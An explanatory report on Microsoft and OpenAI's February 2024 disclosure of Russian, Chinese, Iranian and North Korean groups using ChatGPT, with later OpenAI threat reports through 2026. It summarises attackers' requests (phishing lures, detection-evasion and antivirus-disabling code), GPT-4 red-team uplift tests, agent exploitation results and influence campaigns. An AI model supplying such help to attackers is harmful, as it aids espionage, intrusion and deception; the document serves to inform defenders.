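# Microsoft and OpenAI's February 2024 disclosure of state-affiliated misuse of language models, and what followed

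## February 2024: what the two companies published and how they found the accounts

On 14 February 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced that hacking groups linked to four governments had been using OpenAI's large language models (LLMs). LLMs are AI systems that are trained on text and answer requests in words or computer code. The companies named two groups from China and one each from Russia, North Korea and Iran. The groups had mostly looked things up, translated text and asked for help with code, and neither company reported a new kind of attack. OpenAI closed the accounts it had tied to them.

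Microsoft and OpenAI each published a blog post. Microsoft's, *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI*, is the longer one. A threat actor is a person or group that carries out or attempts hostile activity online. The post profiles each group, sets out principles for dealing with such users, and includes an appendix that sorts attackers' uses of LLMs into nine categories of "tactics, techniques and procedures" (TTPs), the standard term for how an attacker works. Microsoft was working with MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, to add these to two public catalogues of attacker techniques, ATT&CK (for computer intrusions in general) and ATLAS (for attacks involving AI systems). OpenAI's companion post, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024), has a sentence on each group, outlines OpenAI's approach, and refers readers to Microsoft for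 technical detail. Arsenault's *Navigating cyberthreats and strengthening defenses in the era of AI* presented the same findings that day in a Microsoft report on security trends.

Western security officials had warned since 2023 that attackers were abusing such tools, but had given few specifics, according to a Reuters story carried by Carrier Management (2024). OpenAI had results from "red-teaming" its GPT-4 model with outside security experts, in which testers played the attacker and tried to misuse the model. Such tests can measure uplift, which is what an attacker can do with an AI model beyond what the same attacker could do with other available tools. Only records of real use can show what attackers choose to ask and whether they use a chatbot at all, and the two companies had now published summaries of such records. Bob Rotsted, who led cybersecurity threat intelligence at OpenAI,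 told Reuters that this was one of the first times, perhaps the first, that an AI company had publicly discussed how attackers use the technology.

Records of use include only what somebody noticed. Microsoft also called its five profiles "a sample of observed activity", chosen because they best represented the techniques that defenders would need to track. The number of state groups using LLMs at the time may therefore have been higher than five.

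### State-affiliated groups and their names

Microsoft's naming guide defines nation-state actors as people who carry out cyber operations on behalf of a state-aligned programme or under its direction, whether for espionage, money or retribution. This definition covers contractors as well as military units. OpenAI referred to "state-affiliated" groups, and security firms often use an older label, "advanced persistent threat" (APT).

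The group names in the two posts come from a scheme that Microsoft (2023) introduced in April 2023 to replace one based on chemical elements, trees and volcanoes. The second word is a kind of weather and stands for a country: Blizzard for Russia, Typhoon for China, Sandstorm for Iran, Sleet for North Korea. The first word distinguishes groups from the same country. When Microsoft cannot yet attribute a cluster of activity, it uses a temporary label, "Storm" and a four-digit number. It assigns a full name only when it has high confidence about who is behind the activity, and to reach that point it aims to learn the group's infrastructure, tools, victims and motives.

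| Microsoft's name | Earlier name | Microsoft's attribution | Other firms' names for overlapping groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forest Blizzard | Strontium | Russia, military intelligence (GRU) Unit 26165 | APT28, Fancy Bear |
| Emerald Sleet | Thallium | North Korea | Kimsuky, Velvet Chollima |
| Crimson Sandstorm | Curium | Iran, assessed as connected to the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps | Tortoiseshell, Imperial Kitten, Yellow Liderc |
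| Charcoal Typhoon | Chromium | China | Aquatic Panda, ControlX, RedHotel, Bronze University |
| Salmon Typhoon | Sodium | China | APT4, Maverick Panda |

The groups named in the last column overlap with Microsoft's but may not match them exactly, because each security firm defines a group by the evidence it has. Microsoft had tracked all five groups before the disclosure. Its case for linking them to governments rests on that earlier work, and the February posts do not repeat that case. Liu Pengyu, a spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington, told Reuters that China opposed "groundless smears and accusations".

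### Two companies with a shared platform

Microsoft was in an unusual position to help OpenAI. In January 2023 it had announced a multibillion-dollar investment in the company, its third after those of 2019 and 2021. Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, would exclusively host OpenAI's computing, and Microsoft would build OpenAI's models into its own products. OpenAI (2023) said in its announcement that teams from both companies met regularly to review lessons about safe use. In April 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced an amended agreement that lets OpenAI offer its products through any cloud provider and makes Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology non-exclusive.

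In February 2024, Microsoft was both one of the largest security firms in the world, with a view of attackers that OpenAI could not have built up by itself, and a major investor in OpenAI, whose models the attackers were using. It also sold AI security tools and promoted one of them, Copilot for Security, in the post announcing the findings. *Microsoft says Iran, North Korea, Russia and China are beginning to use...* (Bajak, 2024) quoted Gary McGraw, a computer security veteran, who asked why the company did not make more secure models "instead of selling defensive tools for a problem they are helping to create". These interests don't make the findings wrong, but everything the public knows about the five cases comes from two companies with a stake in how people interpret them.

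### From known infrastructure to a closed account

The search began outside the chatbot, with Microsoft's tracking of threat actors. Microsoft wrote that it tracked more than 300 of them, including 160 nation-state actors and 50 ransomware groups (criminals who lock up a victim's data and demand payment). These figures, which Microsoft had already given in April 2023, describe its tracking in general, not the suspects in this investigation. Each threat actor leaves behind what Microsoft calls digital identities and attack infrastructure, such as the servers it works from, the internet addresses it connects from and the accounts it registers. Microsoft's analysts and automated systems compare these traces continually, so when a group changes one part of its set-up, the other parts may still identify it.

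Microsoft then shared its findings with OpenAI. It described them as activity "collected from known threat actor infrastructure". OpenAI could then look for matching activity on its own platform. For instance, if someone logs in to ChatGPT from a server that a known group uses to control its malware, the account probably belongs to that group, even if the registration details suggest otherwise.

OpenAI's investigators then took over. In its post, OpenAI listed the teams involved and said that they use its models to pursue leads, analyse how adversaries interact with the platform and assess those adversaries' broader intentions. Both companies call the last step disruption, which covers disabling accounts, ending services and limiting access. OpenAI wrote that it had terminated the accounts it had identified, and Microsoft wrote that all accounts and assets associated with each group had been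 disabled.

Neither company explained what the traces were or how OpenAI matched them to accounts. It is unclear whether Microsoft had itself seen the groups connecting to an AI service or had only supplied a list of addresses to check. The companies did not say how confident they were in linking each account to a group, how many matches turned out to be innocent, or which of the closed accounts were on Microsoft's services and which on OpenAI's. They published none of the prompts and no indicators of compromise, which are technical traces, such as an internet address or a file's fingerprint, that other defenders could use to recognise the same attacker. When Reuters asked how many accounts they had suspended, Rotsted and Tom Burt, Microsoft's vice president for customer security, would not answer.

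The companies may well have found the February accounts in much the same way that OpenAI found a later group, though neither has confirmed this. In May 2024 a source told OpenAI that a suspected Chinese group was sending OpenAI employees spear-phishing emails, deceptive messages written for particular targets to obtain access or information. According to OpenAI's *SweetSpecter* (2024), investigators examined the infrastructure behind the emails and found a cluster of ChatGPT accounts using it. They then used ChatGPT to sort, translate and summarise what those accounts had asked.

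The missing steps mattered to people with no interest in protecting hackers. Schneier (2024), in *Microsoft Is Spying on Users of Its AI Tools*, argued that the companies could only have known all this by spying on chatbot sessions. Some of his readers objected that investigators might have spotted the groups by other means first and looked at their chats afterwards. Microsoft's description of the search supports these readers on where it began. But it doesn't refute Schneier's point, because a person or program did then read the conversations. Nobody could have learned from connection records alone that an Iranian group had wanted an email to lure prominent feminists to a website. OpenAI must have kept the conversations in a form that its staff could search once they had a name, and it presumably kept other users' conversations the same way. In a later essay on Schneier on Security, *Online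 Privacy and Overfishing*, Schneier and Barath Raghavan recalled that security specialists had found the hackers' use of AI utterly predictable and had immediately asked how Microsoft found out. Some people replied that cloud companies naturally monitor their users. Schneier and Raghavan answered that this only showed how far expectations of privacy had already fallen.

### Judging the sender and judging the request

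Most of the safeguards that users notice in a chatbot work on content. A filter scans a request for signs of harm, or the model refuses to answer because it was trained to refuse certain things. In the one clear example in the February posts, the model refused when Salmon Typhoon asked for help with code that might have had a malicious purpose. OpenAI wrote more broadly in an October 2025 report that its models "consistently refused outright malicious requests" (quoted in The Washington Times, 2025).

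Few of the requests described in the posts were outright malicious. Forest Blizzard asked about satellite communication protocols and radar imaging, and wanted help with simple scripts for handling files. Salmon Typhoon had technical papers translated. An engineering student might send the same messages, and a filter that reads only the text can't stop the Russian military without also stopping the student. Telling them apart requires knowing where the connection comes from and what else has come from there, which is the kind of information Microsoft had. Later cases show the same pattern. The accounts in OpenAI's *Vixen and Keyhole Panda* (2025), which used infrastructure related to two known Chinese groups, asked for help with some plainly hostile tasks, such as guessing passwords in bulk, but also with setting up firewalls, installing software and building Android apps.

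Detection by actor works only if somebody has already identified the group and the group returns by a route that investigators can recognise. It misses a new group, or a known one using a clean server and a newly bought account, whereas a refusal works just as well on an unknown group. Microsoft knew the five groups well, and they had left a traceable connection to their ChatGPT accounts, so the disclosure may be weaker evidence about groups that took more care to hide.

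Microsoft based its policy on the same reasoning. Burt told Reuters that the company did not want the threat actors it tracks to have access to the technology, whether or not they had broken a law or the terms of service. Under this policy, Microsoft could close an account because a group it tracked was using it, even if the group had asked only harmless questions. The ban did not cover Bing, Microsoft's search engine, where the same groups could presumably find much of the same material. Burt defended the difference by saying that AI was new and powerful.

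### What the companies promised to do next

Microsoft set out the policy in four principles. They apply to state groups, cybercriminal syndicates and what it calls "advanced persistent manipulators", groups that run long-lasting influence operations (deceptive attempts to sway opinion or politics while hiding who is behind them).

- **Action.** When Microsoft detects an identified threat actor using its AI services, it will disrupt the activity, for example by disabling accounts.
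- **Notification.** When it detects one using another company's AI, it will promptly tell that company and share the relevant data, so that the company can check the finding and act under its own policies.
- **Collaboration.** It will regularly exchange information with other stakeholders about threat actors' use of AI.
- **Transparency.** It will inform the public about the nature and extent of the use it detects in its own systems, and about the measures it takes, "as appropriate".

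OpenAI's four-part approach overlaps with much of Microsoft's, though its wording mostly covers only state-affiliated groups. OpenAI promised to monitor and disrupt these groups, exchange information with industry partners, and keep informing the public, "when warranted", about what it detects and does. The other part, which Microsoft's principles don't include, was to use what OpenAI learned from these cases to improve its safeguards. OpenAI said this was because the habits of the most sophisticated attackers may later spread to others.

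Only the two transparency clauses commit the companies to telling the public anything. Notification and collaboration can take place privately between firms. The transparency clauses let the companies decide what is "appropriate" or "warranted", with no timetable, minimum content or outside check.

Axios' *White House gets AI firms to take safety pledge* (2023) reported that seven AI companies, including Microsoft and OpenAI, had already made voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023, among them to share information about risks with one another and with the government. The text, reproduced in Digital Watch's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies to manage the risks*, commits the companies to "work toward" sharing information on dangerous capabilities and on attempts to get round safeguards. In *Our commitments to advance safe, secure, and trustworthy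 AI* (2023), Microsoft endorsed the whole list and added pledges of its own. The February principles were more specific, stating whom Microsoft would notify and when. Microsoft also cited President Biden's executive order on AI, which it described as requiring rigorous safety testing and government supervision for AI systems with major effects on security, the economy or public health. It wrote that its actions "align with" the order's request for safety and security standards, but did not say that the order required it to publish anything.

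## What the five groups asked for, and the finding of limited help

### The requests, group by group

Forest Blizzard, the Russian military intelligence group, had the shortest list of requests. It asked about satellites and radar, which Microsoft thought might relate to conventional military operations in Ukraine. It also wanted help with basic programming, such as handling files, selecting data and writing regular expressions (patterns for finding text). Microsoft interpreted the requests as an adversary exploring what a new technology could do. Neither company connected them to a particular break-in.

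Emerald Sleet, a North Korean group, works largely by email. It poses as a university or a non-governmental organisation and persuades experts on North Korea to reply with their views, so it can collect intelligence even if nobody opens an attachment. The group used LLMs to find think tanks, government organisations and experts to approach, and to draft text that Microsoft thought it would probably use in spear-phishing. It also asked about publicly known software vulnerabilities, such as "Follina", a 2022 flaw in a Windows support tool. The remaining requests were for troubleshooting and basic scripts, including one to identify certain user events on a computer.

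The requests from Crimson Sandstorm, an Iranian group, were closer to what an intrusion requires. It had LLMs write phishing emails, including one that claimed to come from an international development agency and another meant to draw prominent feminists to a website the group had built. It also generated snippets of code for scraping web pages, communicating with remote servers, running tasks when a user signs in and sending information from a computer by email. A web developer might need any of these snippets, but they would also have suited the group's usual work. The group is known for custom malware written in .NET, a Microsoft programming platform, and earlier researchers had found that some of its malware received commands by email. The group also tried to get help developing code that evades detection, turning off antivirus software through Windows settings and deleting files after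 a program closes. Microsoft described these as attempts and did not say whether the model produced what the group asked for.

Charcoal Typhoon, one of the two Chinese groups, researched technologies, platforms and vulnerabilities, wrote and refined scripts, and asked for translations that Microsoft thought the group would use to contact or manipulate targets. OpenAI added that the group had looked up companies and cybersecurity tools. Microsoft described the most serious use only vaguely, saying that the group used LLMs for "advanced commands, deeper system access, and control representative of post-compromise behavior", meaning what an attacker does after getting into a network. Microsoft gave no example, and OpenAI did not mention this use.

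The other Chinese group, Salmon Typhoon, mostly used the models as a search engine. Throughout 2023 it asked about intelligence agencies, notable people, regional politics, US influence and other hacking groups. Microsoft thought the group was evaluating whether LLMs were a useful source on sensitive topics. The group also translated computing terms and technical papers, looked for errors in its code, and asked about common ways to hide processes on a computer. When it asked for possibly malicious code, the model refused, the only refusal either company reported in the five cases.

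### Microsoft's labels and MITRE's response

Microsoft sorted each group's requests by technique, which produced 17 entries. Scripting appears for all five groups, reconnaissance for four and social engineering (manipulating people into giving access or information) for three.

| Microsoft's label | Forest Blizzard | Emerald Sleet | Crimson Sandstorm | Charcoal Typhoon | Salmon Typhoon | In the appendix |
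|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-enhanced scripting techniques | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | Yes |
| LLM-informed reconnaissance | ✓ | ✓ | – | ✓ | ✓ | Yes |
| LLM-supported social engineering | – | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – | Yes |
| LLM-refined operational command techniques | – | – | – | ✓ | ✓ | No |
| LLM-assisted vulnerability research | – | ✓ | – | – | – | Yes |
| LLM-enhanced anomaly detection evasion | – | – | ✓ | – | – | Yes |
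| LLM-aided technical translation and explanation | – | – | – | – | ✓ | No |
| LLM-aided development | – | – | – | – | – | Yes |
| LLM-optimized payload crafting | – | – | – | – | – | Yes |
| LLM-directed security feature bypass | – | – | – | – | – | Yes |
| LLM-advised resource development | – | – | – | – | – | Yes |

Microsoft did not apply four of the nine labels in its appendix to any of the five groups. It wrote that it had drawn the list from its analysis and from "other potential misuse of AI", so some of the four may describe misuse it expected but had not seen. The appendix also omits two labels that Microsoft used in the cases, although Microsoft called the list full. A reader who treated the appendix as a record of what the groups did would wrongly conclude that they had used LLMs to get past two-factor authentication, and would miss the post-compromise commands.

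The labels also overlap, so the counts give only a rough idea of what the groups wanted. Microsoft counted Emerald Sleet's questions about known vulnerabilities as vulnerability research but put Charcoal Typhoon's under reconnaissance. Turning off antivirus software sounds like bypassing a security feature, yet Microsoft filed it under evasion.

Microsoft explained in *Cyber Signals* (2024) that it wanted the labels in MITRE's catalogues so that security teams everywhere could anticipate and recognise AI-assisted threats. On 11 March 2024 MITRE created a single ATT&CK entry, "Artificial Intelligence", rather than adopting the nine labels as separate entries. It covers reconnaissance, basic scripts, social engineering and payloads. Y-Security's copy of the entry, *T1588.007 Artificial Intelligence* (2024), lists both February posts among the references. In March 2025 MITRE added a similar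 entry, "Generative AI", to ATLAS without citing Microsoft's post.

One likely reason is that ATT&CK classifies what attackers do, whatever tools they use, so a phishing email is phishing whether or not a chatbot wrote it. Positive Technologies' *MITRE has released the scheduled ATT&CK Matrix v19 update* (2026) explains that AI makes attacks faster and cheaper without changing the underlying actions. MITRE has since moved some way towards Microsoft's idea. In March 2026 it created an entry for attackers who use public AI services for research, *Query Public AI Services* (2026). One of its examples is Kimsuky, which overlaps with Emerald Sleet, using LLMs to identify think tanks, government organisations and experts. This closely matches Microsoft's case from two years earlier. *Generate Content* (2026), created the same day, covers phishing lures and fake personas whether people or AI tools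 made them.

OpenAI was the main company to keep using Microsoft's labels. It classified requests with them in *Influence and cyber operations* (2024) under the heading "LLM ATT&CK Framework Category", which could easily suggest that MITRE had adopted them. It used the same heading in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), from Claude's developer Anthropic, instead sorted the activity of 832 banned accounts by ordinary ATT&CK techniques. Microsoft had hoped for a common vocabulary, but none emerged, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's counts cannot be compared directly.

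### Three claims about limited help

In February 2024 the companies made three reassuring claims, which need different kinds of evidence. They said that they had seen no new attack technique, that they had seen no significant attack, and that the models added little to what attackers could already do without AI.

Microsoft wrote that neither company had yet observed "particularly novel or unique" techniques. The cases support this, since spies translated papers and looked up experts long before chatbots existed, and a search engine or a programming forum would have served for most of the requests. But attackers can get much more done with the same techniques. Microsoft compared AI to "another productivity tool", and a group that could write to a hundred experts in the time it once needed for ten might find more victims.

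Microsoft also reported that its research with OpenAI had "not identified significant attacks employing the LLMs we monitor closely". Microsoft was well placed to look because it tracks the groups' attacks as well as their infrastructure, but it did not define "significant" or explain how it had searched. A phishing email or script may carry no sign that a chatbot wrote it, and the AI company cannot track it once an attacker copies it out of the chat. Microsoft described Forest Blizzard as extremely active throughout the war in Ukraine. If ChatGPT had written a few lines of a script used in one of the group's attacks, investigators might never have found out.

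OpenAI wrote beneath the title of its post that its findings "show" that its models offer only "limited, incremental capabilities for malicious cybersecurity tasks". The body of the post makes a weaker claim, that the groups' activities were "consistent with" earlier red-team assessments, which had found that GPT-4 added only a limited amount to publicly available tools without AI. The same activities are consistent with other explanations too. Groups that had only started to experiment would ask simple questions even if the model could do much more for them, and Microsoft described Forest Blizzard, Charcoal Typhoon and Salmon Typhoon as exploring. The claim that GPT-4 adds little to non-AI tools therefore depends on the red-team tests.

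### The earlier tests of GPT-4

OpenAI had published the results of those tests in March 2023 in its *GPT-4 Technical Report*. It recruited outside researchers and professionals in fields from cybersecurity to healthcare, first tested the areas where it guessed the risks were highest, and then adjusted. It repeated the rounds as it added safeguards. The cybersecurity experts tried to use GPT-4 to find, assess and exploit software vulnerabilities. They also tried to use it for social engineering, including choosing targets and writing spear-phishing messages, and judged whether it improved on existing tools.

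GPT-4 could explain some vulnerabilities if the source code was short enough to fit in its context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. OpenAI reported that it did badly at building exploits, the code that takes advantage of a vulnerability. In social engineering, it struggled with factual tasks such as listing targets, but it wrote realistic messages when the testers supplied background on the person. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 did not improve on existing tools for reconnaissance, exploiting vulnerabilities or finding a way through a network, and was worse than them at discovering new vulnerabilities. It blamed the short context window and the model's tendency to make things up. It also thought that GPT-4 might speed up some work, such as going through logs. The phrase "limited, incremental" therefore covers both tasks where the model was no help and a few where it was useful.

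These tests compared GPT-4 with other tools, which can't be done using account records. But red-teaming is better suited to finding problems than to measuring an effect. OpenAI's few-paragraph summary of the cybersecurity tests gives no scores and mentions no control group doing the same tasks without the model. The testers were also experts, who may gain less than beginners from a model that explains code.

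A separate objection was that a chatbot is the wrong thing to test. In IT Brew's *Teams of GPT-4 agents prove adept at autonomously exploiting zero days* (June 2024), Daniel Kang, who studied AI agents (models that use tools to carry out a task over many steps), argued that the leading AI companies were wrong to say their models were no better than automatic scanners at finding vulnerabilities, because they had looked only at what the models could do in a chat. His team had successfully used several GPT-4 agents working together to exploit "zero days", flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about. In another study by Kang and three colleagues, GPT-4 could exploit 87% of the "one-day" vulnerabilities they tried, meaning flaws already public but not yet fixed everywhere, according to Gregory in *ChatGPT 4 can exploit 87% of one-day vulnerabilities*. Neither Microsoft nor OpenAI reported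 that any of the five groups had built such agents, but Kang's results suggest that OpenAI's tests had underestimated what a capable attacker could get out of the same model.

A later comparison supports OpenAI's finding of limited help in the case of phishing. Splunk, a security software company, found that LLMs had little advantage over existing tools in producing phishing text, even when the attacker was writing in another language. The company inferred in *Autonomous Adversaries* that composing emails is not what holds attackers back. If this is right, the three groups that wanted help with their messages may have gained little beyond convenience.

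### What records of accounts leave out

Measuring uplift means comparing the same group's work with and without the model. For Emerald Sleet, this might mean comparing how long the group took to write a convincing email, and how many experts replied, before and after it had ChatGPT. Microsoft and OpenAI had no such data. They could see requests and answers but had to guess at their purposes, so their descriptions often use words such as "likely" and "appear". Because the companies withheld the prompts and the number of accounts, outsiders can't tell how many questions a group sent or check whether "basic" was a fair description of the scripts.

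The choice of groups may also have affected the result. The hackers Microsoft already knew were established organisations with their own malware and years of practice, so they may have had less to gain from language models than beginners would. Groups that hid well enough to escape the search may have benefited most. Nobody outside the companies can say which effect was larger. AVIXA's *Microsoft and OpenAI* reported that Sherrod DeGrippo, Microsoft's director of threat intelligence strategy, acknowledged that the company would not necessarily see everything.

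OpenAI's records also didn't cover other companies' models or models that people download and run on their own computers. In early 2024 this may not have mattered much for the most demanding uses. Kang's team had picked GPT-4 because nearly every open-source model it tried was "just really bad" as an agent. But a group could have used a weaker model for translation and simple scripts without leaving any trace at OpenAI. In Schneier on Security's *Report on the Malicious Uses of AI* (2025), Schneier called such disclosures a "brief window" because he expected attackers to run models locally soon. In August 2026 the security firm Genians reported signs that Kimsuky had built its own local LLM environments.

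### How outsiders saw it, and why the companies published

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, had published *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* in January 2024. It judged that every type of attacker was already using AI to some degree, and that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of attacks over the next two years. It expected the increase to come from improvements to existing techniques. Lindy Cameron, who led the NCSC, called the change "evolutionary not revolutionary" in a statement quoted in TechRepublic's *UK Study*.

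This agrees with Microsoft and OpenAI about new techniques, but the NCSC was less dismissive of uplift. It judged that AI was already making attackers more capable at reconnaissance and social engineering, whereas OpenAI's testers had found no improvement over existing tools in reconnaissance. The two were not assessing quite the same thing, since the NCSC considered AI in general and looked ahead to 2025, while OpenAI had tested one model in early 2023. Still, reconnaissance and social engineering account for seven of the 17 entries in Microsoft's cases, so if the NCSC was right, the five groups were using LLMs in areas where the models did help.

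The NCSC also expected the benefits to vary with skill. *Global ransomware threat expected to rise with AI* says that AI would help relatively unskilled criminals gain access to systems and gather information. More advanced uses would still require human expertise, so only groups that were already capable could manage them. One such use was creating malware that gets past security filters. According to Digital Watch's *UK NCSC*, the agency thought this would depend on training a model with good examples of exploits, and saw a realistic possibility that highly capable states had enough malware to do so. A state that trained its own model this way would have had no reason to ask ChatGPT, and OpenAI's records would not have revealed it.

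Other reactions ranged from unsurprised to alarmed. Amit Yoran, chief executive of the security firm Tenable, told reporters that "of course" bad actors were using large language models (Fortune, 2024). A post on the Effective Altruism Forum welcomed "very tangible evidence" of dangers that people in AI safety had warned about. One commenter was surprised that state hackers would use a commercial product, and wondered how many were merely close to a state. The headline of ITPro's *Microsoft and OpenAI warn state-backed threat actors are using generative AI* described the groups as using it "en masse". Neither company had said that, and five groups with an unknown number of accounts are not enough to establish it.

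Both companies explained why they published even though the models had helped the attackers little. Microsoft said it wanted to expose "early-stage, incremental moves" by well-known attackers and to tell other defenders how it was blocking them. OpenAI argued that sharing such information makes everyone better prepared. Microsoft's advice did not depend on AI. It recommended multifactor authentication, which requires more than a password, and "Zero Trust" security, which checks every request for access, even from inside the network. Microsoft reasoned that attackers might use AI to improve their existing methods but would still trick people and look for unsecured devices and accounts.

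## 2024 to 2026: regular threat reports and changes in misuse monitoring

OpenAI published its next disclosure, *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024), on 30 May, fifteen weeks after the first. It dealt with a different kind of user, influence operations, and described five: two from Russia, one from China, one from Iran and one run by STOIC, a commercial company in Israel. The operators had used OpenAI's models to write comments and articles, invent names and biographies for social media accounts, translate texts and debug simple code. Social media companies had published similar reports for years, and OpenAI wrote that it was sharing its findings "as other tech companies do".

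### From collections to single cases

For almost two years after that, OpenAI published a collection of cases roughly every four months. OpenAI said in *An update on disrupting deceptive uses of AI* (9 October 2024) that it had disrupted more than 20 operations and deceptive networks since the start of the year. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (21 February 2025) was the first collection to include scams. It also covered an apparent surveillance operation from China, whose operators had used or tried to use models from OpenAI and another American lab.

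OpenAI thought that four of the ten cases in the June 2025 collection probably came from China. The other six included fraudulent job applications that resembled known North Korean schemes, and "High Five", in which a Philippine marketing company posted thousands of comments about domestic politics. Between February 2024 and October 2025, OpenAI disrupted and reported more than 40 networks. It published the next collection, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, on 25 February 2026. The collection has seven cases: four influence operations, two scams, and one set of accounts that looked up information about Americans and drafted emails to officials and policy analysts. None centres on malware, although the series began with a report on hackers.

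These totals are weak evidence of how common misuse is. The October 2024 figure counts operations that OpenAI disrupted, while the October 2025 figure counts networks that it both disrupted and reported. Either number could rise because OpenAI hired more investigators or decided to publish more. The summary of the February 2026 collection includes no new total.

OpenAI then moved towards shorter posts about one or two cases:

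- **10 June 2026.** OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) covers two groups of accounts, probably Chinese. One blamed data centres for rising electricity prices, and the other attacked American tariffs. According to OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), operators also invented American and Chinese-immigrant personas to encourage an influencer who criticised the United States.
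- **31 July 2026.** OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) is about a network in Cambodia that ran investment, romance and gambling scams and impersonated the police.
- **25 August 2026.** OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) is about accounts that promoted the "International Burke Institute", a supposed think tank in Israel.
- **8 October 2026.** OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* covers one Russian and one Iranian campaign.

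OpenAI also reissued older cases as separate pages. *Cyber Operation* (2025), for example, repeats a case from the October 2025 collection. OpenAI can publish a short post as soon as an investigation ends and include more detail about the case. But the collections also compared cases, which allowed OpenAI to report in October 2025 that a growing number of operators were using models from several companies.

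The range of subjects was still widening, and now included attempts to copy the model itself. The News International's *ChatGPT under attack?* (2026) reported on 1 October that OpenAI had found more than 15,000 accounts trying to "distil" the model behind ChatGPT, or copy its abilities by collecting its answers.

### The campaign against Japan's prime minister

In mid-October 2025 a ChatGPT user asked for help planning a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's first female prime minister later that month. She had publicly criticised human rights conditions in Inner Mongolia, a region of China. OpenAI linked the user to Chinese law enforcement. Under the plan, operators would spread negative comments about Takaichi, email complaints to politicians while posing as foreign residents, stir up discontent over the cost of living, accuse her of far-right leanings, encourage anger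 at American tariffs, and post favourable comments about life in Inner Mongolia. The model refused to advise on the plan, and the user stopped writing for a while.

At the end of October the user returned and asked ChatGPT to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. The report followed the draft plan on every theme except Inner Mongolia and mentioned hashtags the operators had launched, including one meaning "right-wing symbiont". OpenAI's investigators searched for that hashtag and found it on X, Blogspot and the Japanese art site Pixiv from late October onwards, next to memes mocking Takaichi. The memes did not appear to come from OpenAI's models, so OpenAI concluded that the operation had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT. The evidence is circumstantial, but it is better than anything the companies published in February 2024, because anyone can look up the hashtag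 and the posts.

Very few people saw the operation's videos and memes. By 28 November, no video on the YouTube channel that OpenAI found had more than four views, and the most-viewed meme on Pixiv had 108. According to the user's own report, social media platforms had removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts within days. The operators lost some help with planning when the model refused, but the account removals probably did more to limit the audience.

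The same user had ChatGPT edit reports on a much larger effort called "cyber special operations". The reports referred to hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts, more than 100 tactics, and Chinese models such as DeepSeek and Qwen running on the operators' own machines. OpenAI could match some of this to public traces. One report described spreading a fake obituary and gravestone photographs for Jie Lijian, a living dissident, and Voice of America's Chinese service had reported such a campaign in 2023. The figures for staff and accounts come mostly from the user's documents, and officials reporting on their own work have a motive to exaggerate it.

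### Dark Clark and the impact scale

In its October 2026 post, OpenAI named the Russian campaign "Dark Clark" after Mia Clark, the invented head of a Latin American think tank called the Social Research Center. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reported that the centre presented itself as a research platform on India's relations with the region. The operators hired local researchers, who wrote most of the centre's material themselves and apparently did not know they were working for Russians. The campaign mainly aimed to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America.

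In their work around the centre, the operators used ChatGPT to write fake leaked documents, scripts for audio recordings and reports to their superiors. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*, described a fake clip of a Ukrainian consul insulting Ecuadorians. In another fake clip, a supposed employee of Bolivia's state water company said that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz, which the government denied. Lautman (2026), in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network*, described an episode in Peru. Operators posing as education officials emailed schools instructions to hold events about the Ukrainian nationalist Stepan Bandera, and then placed stories about "extremist" Ukrainian propaganda in Peruvian and Polish media. A Polish member of the European Parliament responded to one of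 the articles.

Johnson and Lautman both reported that OpenAI gave Dark Clark a 5 on a six-point scale that grades influence operations by how far their messages spread. Ben Nimmo devised the scale for the Brookings Institution in 2020, before he joined OpenAI as an investigator, and OpenAI had used it since May 2024. Johnson called Dark Clark and the Iranian campaign, "Bogus Bylines", the first that OpenAI considered high-impact. Lautman wrote that Dark Clark was the first Category 5 operation OpenAI had reported disrupting.

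| Category | What it takes | OpenAI's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One platform, with no spread beyond the operation's own circle | – |
| 2 | Several platforms without spread to real communities, or such spread on one platform | High Five; none of the five operations of May 2024 scored higher |
| 3 | Several platforms, with spread to real communities | International Burke Institute (low end); accounts linked to Rybar, a Russian network (top end) |
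| 4 | Coverage in mainstream media | Bogus Bylines |
| 5 | Amplification by prominent people | Dark Clark |
| 6 | A policy response or other concrete action, or a call for violence | None |

A high rating does not mean that anybody changed their mind, and it does not measure how much AI contributed. Antoniuk quoted OpenAI's view that the two October campaigns "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age" and used AI to make some of the work easier. Dark Clark's success seems to have depended more on paid staff and convincing forgeries than on the volume of text a model could produce. OpenAI had made a similar point in February 2026 about the Rybar accounts. Some of their AI-written posts received tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch received almost none, and OpenAI thought the popularity of the posting account probably explained the difference.

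Lautman also noted that in some reports to their superiors, the operators exaggerated their results or took credit for events they had not caused. The fact-checks and official denials are stronger evidence of reach because they came from outside the operation.

### What closing an account achieves

Some operators try to regain access after a ban. After OpenAI banned the High Five accounts, it believed that the same people had tried several times to return. Its June and October 2025 collections each have a case under the heading "Recidivist Influence Activity". OpenAI does not offer its models in Russia, but the Burke Institute and Dark Clark operators both got around this with VPNs, which hide where a connection comes from.

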